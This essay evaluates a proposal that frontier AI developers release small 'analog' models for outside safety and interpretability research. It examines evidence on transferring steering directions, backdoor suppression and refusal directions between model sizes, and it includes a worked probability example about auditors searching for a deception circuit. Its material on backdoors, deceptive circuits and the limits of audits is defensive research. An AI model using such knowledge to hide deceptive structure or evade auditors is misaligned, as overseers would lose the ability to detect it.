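An auditor who develops a detector on small models needs a reason to expect it to work on the large model that people use. The small model might be a better guide if its developer built it to resemble the large one. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments require any company that releases a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to release a small "analog" of it within three months. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent of the frontier model's parameters and the same or a very similar architecture. The developer would train it on the same data, distil the frontier model into it, and publish its weights under an open licence.

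### The case for analog models

Outsiders who study a closed model now have to use open models that may have little in common with it. An analog, a scaled-down copy of the closed model, would share its corpus, architecture and ancestry, so if a tool failed to transfer, the difference in size would be the most likely cause. Developers could release an analog without publishing the corpus. Upadhyay and colleagues also note that more than 60 peer-reviewed studies have used derivatives of Meta's open LLaMA models to develop safety and interpretability tools. This is good evidence that open weights attract safety research, but it does not test the analog idea, because LLaMA was not a scaled-down copy of a closed model.

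Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1 per cent of a frontier model's training budget. Training from scratch accounts for $70,053, and the rest pays for distillation, safety fine-tuning and three years of hosting. This estimate is hard to reconcile with training on identical data. If both models use all their parameters on every token, the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a model with 0.5 to 5 per cent of the parameters needs 0.5 to 5 per cent of the computation to train on the same text. For a frontier model that cost $93 million to train, that is about $0.5 million to $4.7 million. The $70,053 would therefore cover only about 1.5 to 15 per cent of the corpus. A few million dollars is still a small part of a frontier budget, so the proposal remains affordable, but the $93,000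 model would not meet the proposal's own requirement of identical data.

### What the cited experiments tested

The proposal depends on the premise that safety findings transfer reliably from small models to much larger ones. Upadhyay and colleagues' leading example is a 2025 study by Oozeer and others (Oozeer also co-wrote the proposal). According to the proposal, a steering direction that suppressed a planted backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters also worked in models with 1.5 and 3 billion. The transferred direction cut the trigger's success rate from almost 100 per cent to less than 5 per cent. The largest model in that experiment was six times the size of the smallest, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog.

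In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) used a linear map to transfer steering directions from one model to another. They fitted the map to the two models' unembedding vectors for 100,000 tokens. Each token has one unembedding vector, and its score rises when the model's final state points along that vector. If a direction makes "wait" and "delay" more likely in the small model, the mapped direction should do the same in the large one. For seven behaviours, including sycophancy and survival instinct, directions from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly shifted an 8-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice answers much as its own directions did.

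Upadhyay and colleagues cite the study by Lee and colleagues as evidence that token vectors have nearly the same layout in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues found this for Llama's unembedding vectors, but not for the input vectors of the larger Llama models, and similarity was low across the Gemma 2 family. They compared models only within families. They had no information about the training data, so they assumed that it overlapped heavily within each family. The two small Llama models were also made by pruning a larger one.

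Armstrong and colleagues later provided better evidence for the proposal by transferring a refusal direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one with its full effect. The two models are within the proposed size range. However, the map was fitted partly to harmful and harmless prompts, so the map alone could have rebuilt much of the direction.

Upadhyay and colleagues also write that labels from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, let GPT-4 recover over 90 per cent of its performance on three benchmarks: MMLU, APPS and TruthfulQA. The paper they cite does not report this. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model's answers as training labels for a larger model. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one recovered:

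PGR = (A − W) / (C − W).

W is the small model's accuracy, A is the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and C is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If W is 60, A is 84 and C is 90, the large model recovers 80 per cent of the gap between W and C. A is also 93 per cent of C, but that is a much easier standard, since W is already 67 per cent of C.

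With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median recovery on 22 language tasks was about 25 per cent. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers raised it to nearly 80 per cent. The 22 tasks did not include any of the three benchmarks. Recovery was usually only about 10 per cent on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a standard step in alignment training. The supervisors were small models that shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, not GPT-2. Students did better than their supervisors by not copying all of their mistakes, and larger students copied fewer of them, so success did not require the two models to be alike.

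The claim about features has even less support. Upadhyay and colleagues cite *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that features in models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters match almost one to one. But Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers of the same size, trained on the same data from different seeds. The median correlation between a feature and its closest counterpart in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for single neurons. They call this "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for". Because the two models differed only in seed, the result is useful as a ceiling on how closely features might match across sizes, but it doesn't show how size affects the match.

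Upadhyay and colleagues rely on *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) to explain why tools should transfer. But the convergence it describes happens as models grow. If large models are alike because they have approached a shared picture of the world, a small model has not yet come as close to it. The hypothesis therefore suggests that two frontier models may resemble each other more than either resembles its own analog. The trend is also narrower than the hypothesis implies. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, the link between performance and similarity is limited to nearest-neighbour overlap, which fits what Gröger and colleagues found after correcting the global scores.

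*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that correlations between models cannot settle what their states represent. For example, a state that is active for both foxes and reddish dogs might represent foxes, with some errors, or reddish animals in general. Two models could agree closely on a test set even if one represents foxes and the other represents reddish animals. The paper recommends studying how models use their representations in tasks. For safety tools, this means testing interventions as well as similarity.

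The cited experiments therefore support the weaker premise that some steering directions transfer between related models of moderately different size. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that research on transfer is at an early stage and that some behaviours may appear only in frontier models.

If analogs did prove reliable, it would still be unclear why, because each would be trained on the same data as its frontier model and also distilled from it. The reason matters to anyone who wants to relax the requirements, for instance by letting developers distil the analog on public text, though it may not matter to a regulator who only wants a working stand-in. A developer could investigate by releasing a second analog trained on the same data without distillation and a third distilled on different data.

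### Why small experiments cannot establish their own reach

Further experiments on small models would not settle whether their results extrapolate. König and colleagues explain why by defining the effect of a change a to a training recipe ψ, which includes the architecture, data and random seeds:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ].

This is the average outcome y with the change minus the average outcome without it. If ψ′ is a scaled-down version of the recipe, the small experiment has external validity when

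τ(a, y; ψ′) = τ(a, y; ψ).

Training more small models gives a more precise estimate of how a change in training data affects small models, but it doesn't measure the effect in a large one. Suppose that adding discussion of AI testing to the corpus raises a probe's score by 5 points in models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. At 400 billion parameters, the effect might be the same, or it might disappear because the larger model learns the concept even without the added text.

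Extrapolating from small training runs can work very well. König and colleagues cite DeepSeek researchers who accurately predicted a 67-billion-parameter model's performance from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. But the researchers could confirm the prediction only by training the large model. Several studies have found that the scaling laws behind such predictions hold only while the composition of the training data stays the same, which is a reason to train an analog on the same data as the large model.

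Developers could make the missing measurements, since they would have both the proxy and the frontier model. Upadhyay and colleagues recommend ongoing validation and feedback between developers, academics and regulators, but their release requirements do not require developers to test outsiders' tools on the frontier model and publish the results. Without developers' cooperation, outsiders could not transfer a steering direction to the frontier model by any of the mapping methods described so far, because fitting a map requires the closed model's activations or unembedding vectors.

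### Proxies fitted to one network

Researchers also use "proxy" in a different sense. Barez and colleagues apply it to sparse autoencoders and cross-layer transcoders, which reconstruct a network's activations from sparse features. A researcher fits these replacement models to the activations of one particular network to make its computation easier to read. A small proxy model is instead a separate language model, and the main risk in using one is that the large model works differently. The main risk with a replacement model is that the researcher misdescribes the network being studied.

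A researcher with access to the original network can test a replacement directly with an interchange intervention. The researcher runs two prompts, copies the value of a feature from one run into the other, and makes the corresponding change in the original network. If the outputs change in the same way, the replacement probably follows the same computation, at least for that feature. Accurate reconstruction alone is weaker evidence, because two networks can produce the same output by different algorithms. When a researcher studies a frontier model by fitting a sparse autoencoder to its analog, the autoencoder may compute differently from the analog, and the analog may also compute differently from the frontier model.

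### Four conclusions about the larger model

When a researcher studies a small model to learn about a large one, some conclusions are safer than others. The researcher might conclude that the large model contains the same structure, that the structure is in the same place, that the same research method will work, or that something missing from the small model is also missing from the large one.

A structure found in a small model is most likely to exist in a larger one if it is simple and helps predict almost any text. For example, the preceding-token heads that Trott studied appeared at every size, slightly earlier and more strongly in larger models. Trott suggests looking for components that are obviously useful for predicting tokens, rather than starting from human categories. There are exceptions, because small models have some peculiarities, such as the late-layer change that Xu found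 only in narrower Pythia models. Changing the corpus should have little effect on structures that nearly any text encourages, such as induction heads, but is much more likely to affect specialised ones, such as a feature for the positions of one political party.

A structure's location is less dependable. It can vary even when model size and data stay the same. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, the heads that Trott studied formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Relative depth carried over for truth probes in Qwen 2.5 but not for evaluation awareness. A location found in a small model is therefore a reasonable place to start searching a larger one, but it doesn't justify monitoring only one layer. Few studies have tested how far a structure moves when the corpus changes.

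When model size and training data change, a method is more likely to keep working than a tool fitted to the small model, because the researcher can fit the method again on the large model. For example, subtracting average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful prompts produces usable refusal directions in models of many sizes from different developers. The researcher still needs suitable prompts, and if a map is used to transfer a fitted tool, the data used to fit the map must cover the relevant inputs well.

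The best method can also change with model size. Burns and colleagues found that the added confidence term made results slightly worse for small students but greatly improved them for large ones, so a researcher with only small students might have abandoned it. Changing the training data can cause a similar problem. A detector that works on narrowly fine-tuned models may be responding to traces of the fine-tuning that a broadly trained model would lack.

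The weakest conclusion to draw from a small proxy is that a structure is absent from the large model. An auditor can fail to find a structure in a small model because the model is too small, because its training data contained too few examples, or because the search missed it. In any of these cases, the large model might still have the structure.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a failed search can prove. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a frontier model contains a circuit for deceiving its overseers. If it does, there is a 50 per cent chance that the analog has the circuit too, and an 80 per cent chance that the auditor would then find it. The search therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the frontier model has no such circuit, the auditor still reports one 5 per cent of the time. After a positive result, the probability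 that the frontier model has the circuit is

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67.

After a negative result, it is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14.

Finding the circuit in the analog raises the probability that the frontier model has it from 20 to 67 per cent, but a failed search lowers it only to 14 per cent. If training on identical data meant that the analog shared the frontier model's circuit 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, a failed search would lower the probability to 12 per cent, which is still too high for the auditor to call the frontier model safe.

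In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, someone who had tested only the smaller models might have concluded that the training was harmless.

A developer could make negative results more informative by recording how often an analog reveals structures already known to exist in the frontier model. If it had revealed 18 out of 20, a failed search would be much stronger evidence that the frontier model lacks a structure than if it had revealed 10. But success with known structures might not extend to deception, especially if deception depends on abilities that the analog lacks.

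### Whether outsiders could match the data

Outsiders know too little about the training data to build a matched proxy themselves. Developers' published documents typically list broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material and text written by other models, without giving the proportions. König and colleagues note that the data mixture is commonly missing even for models with open weights, and that developers of closed models routinely keep the parameter count secret. An outsider may therefore not even know whether a proxy falls within the 0.5 to 5 per cent range.

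Research papers sometimes give more specific details. Burns and colleagues mention that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher. This is useful to someone studying chess circuits, but it does not show how many games there were or what share of the corpus they made up.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the Act's preamble, this summary should be broad in scope and not technically detailed. The European Commission's template covers the main sources, rough size ranges and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. It doesn't require a list of documents or an exact mixture, so two corpora could fit the same summary even if code made up 10 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other.

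With such a summary, an outsider could collect similar public text and guess the proportions, but could not obtain private or licensed material or reproduce undisclosed filtering. Training the proxy on a closed model's answers would give the two some shared lineage, though the answers contain much less information than the full output probabilities a developer can use. Outsiders can match the training data exactly in open families such as Pythia, whose developers published the corpus, but the largest of those models are far less capable than frontier systems.

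Only the developer of a frontier model can build a matched proxy for it. The proposal would require only a general description of the proxy's training data, so outsiders could not confirm that the two models were trained on the same text. To check this, an independent auditor would need confidential access to both sets of training records.
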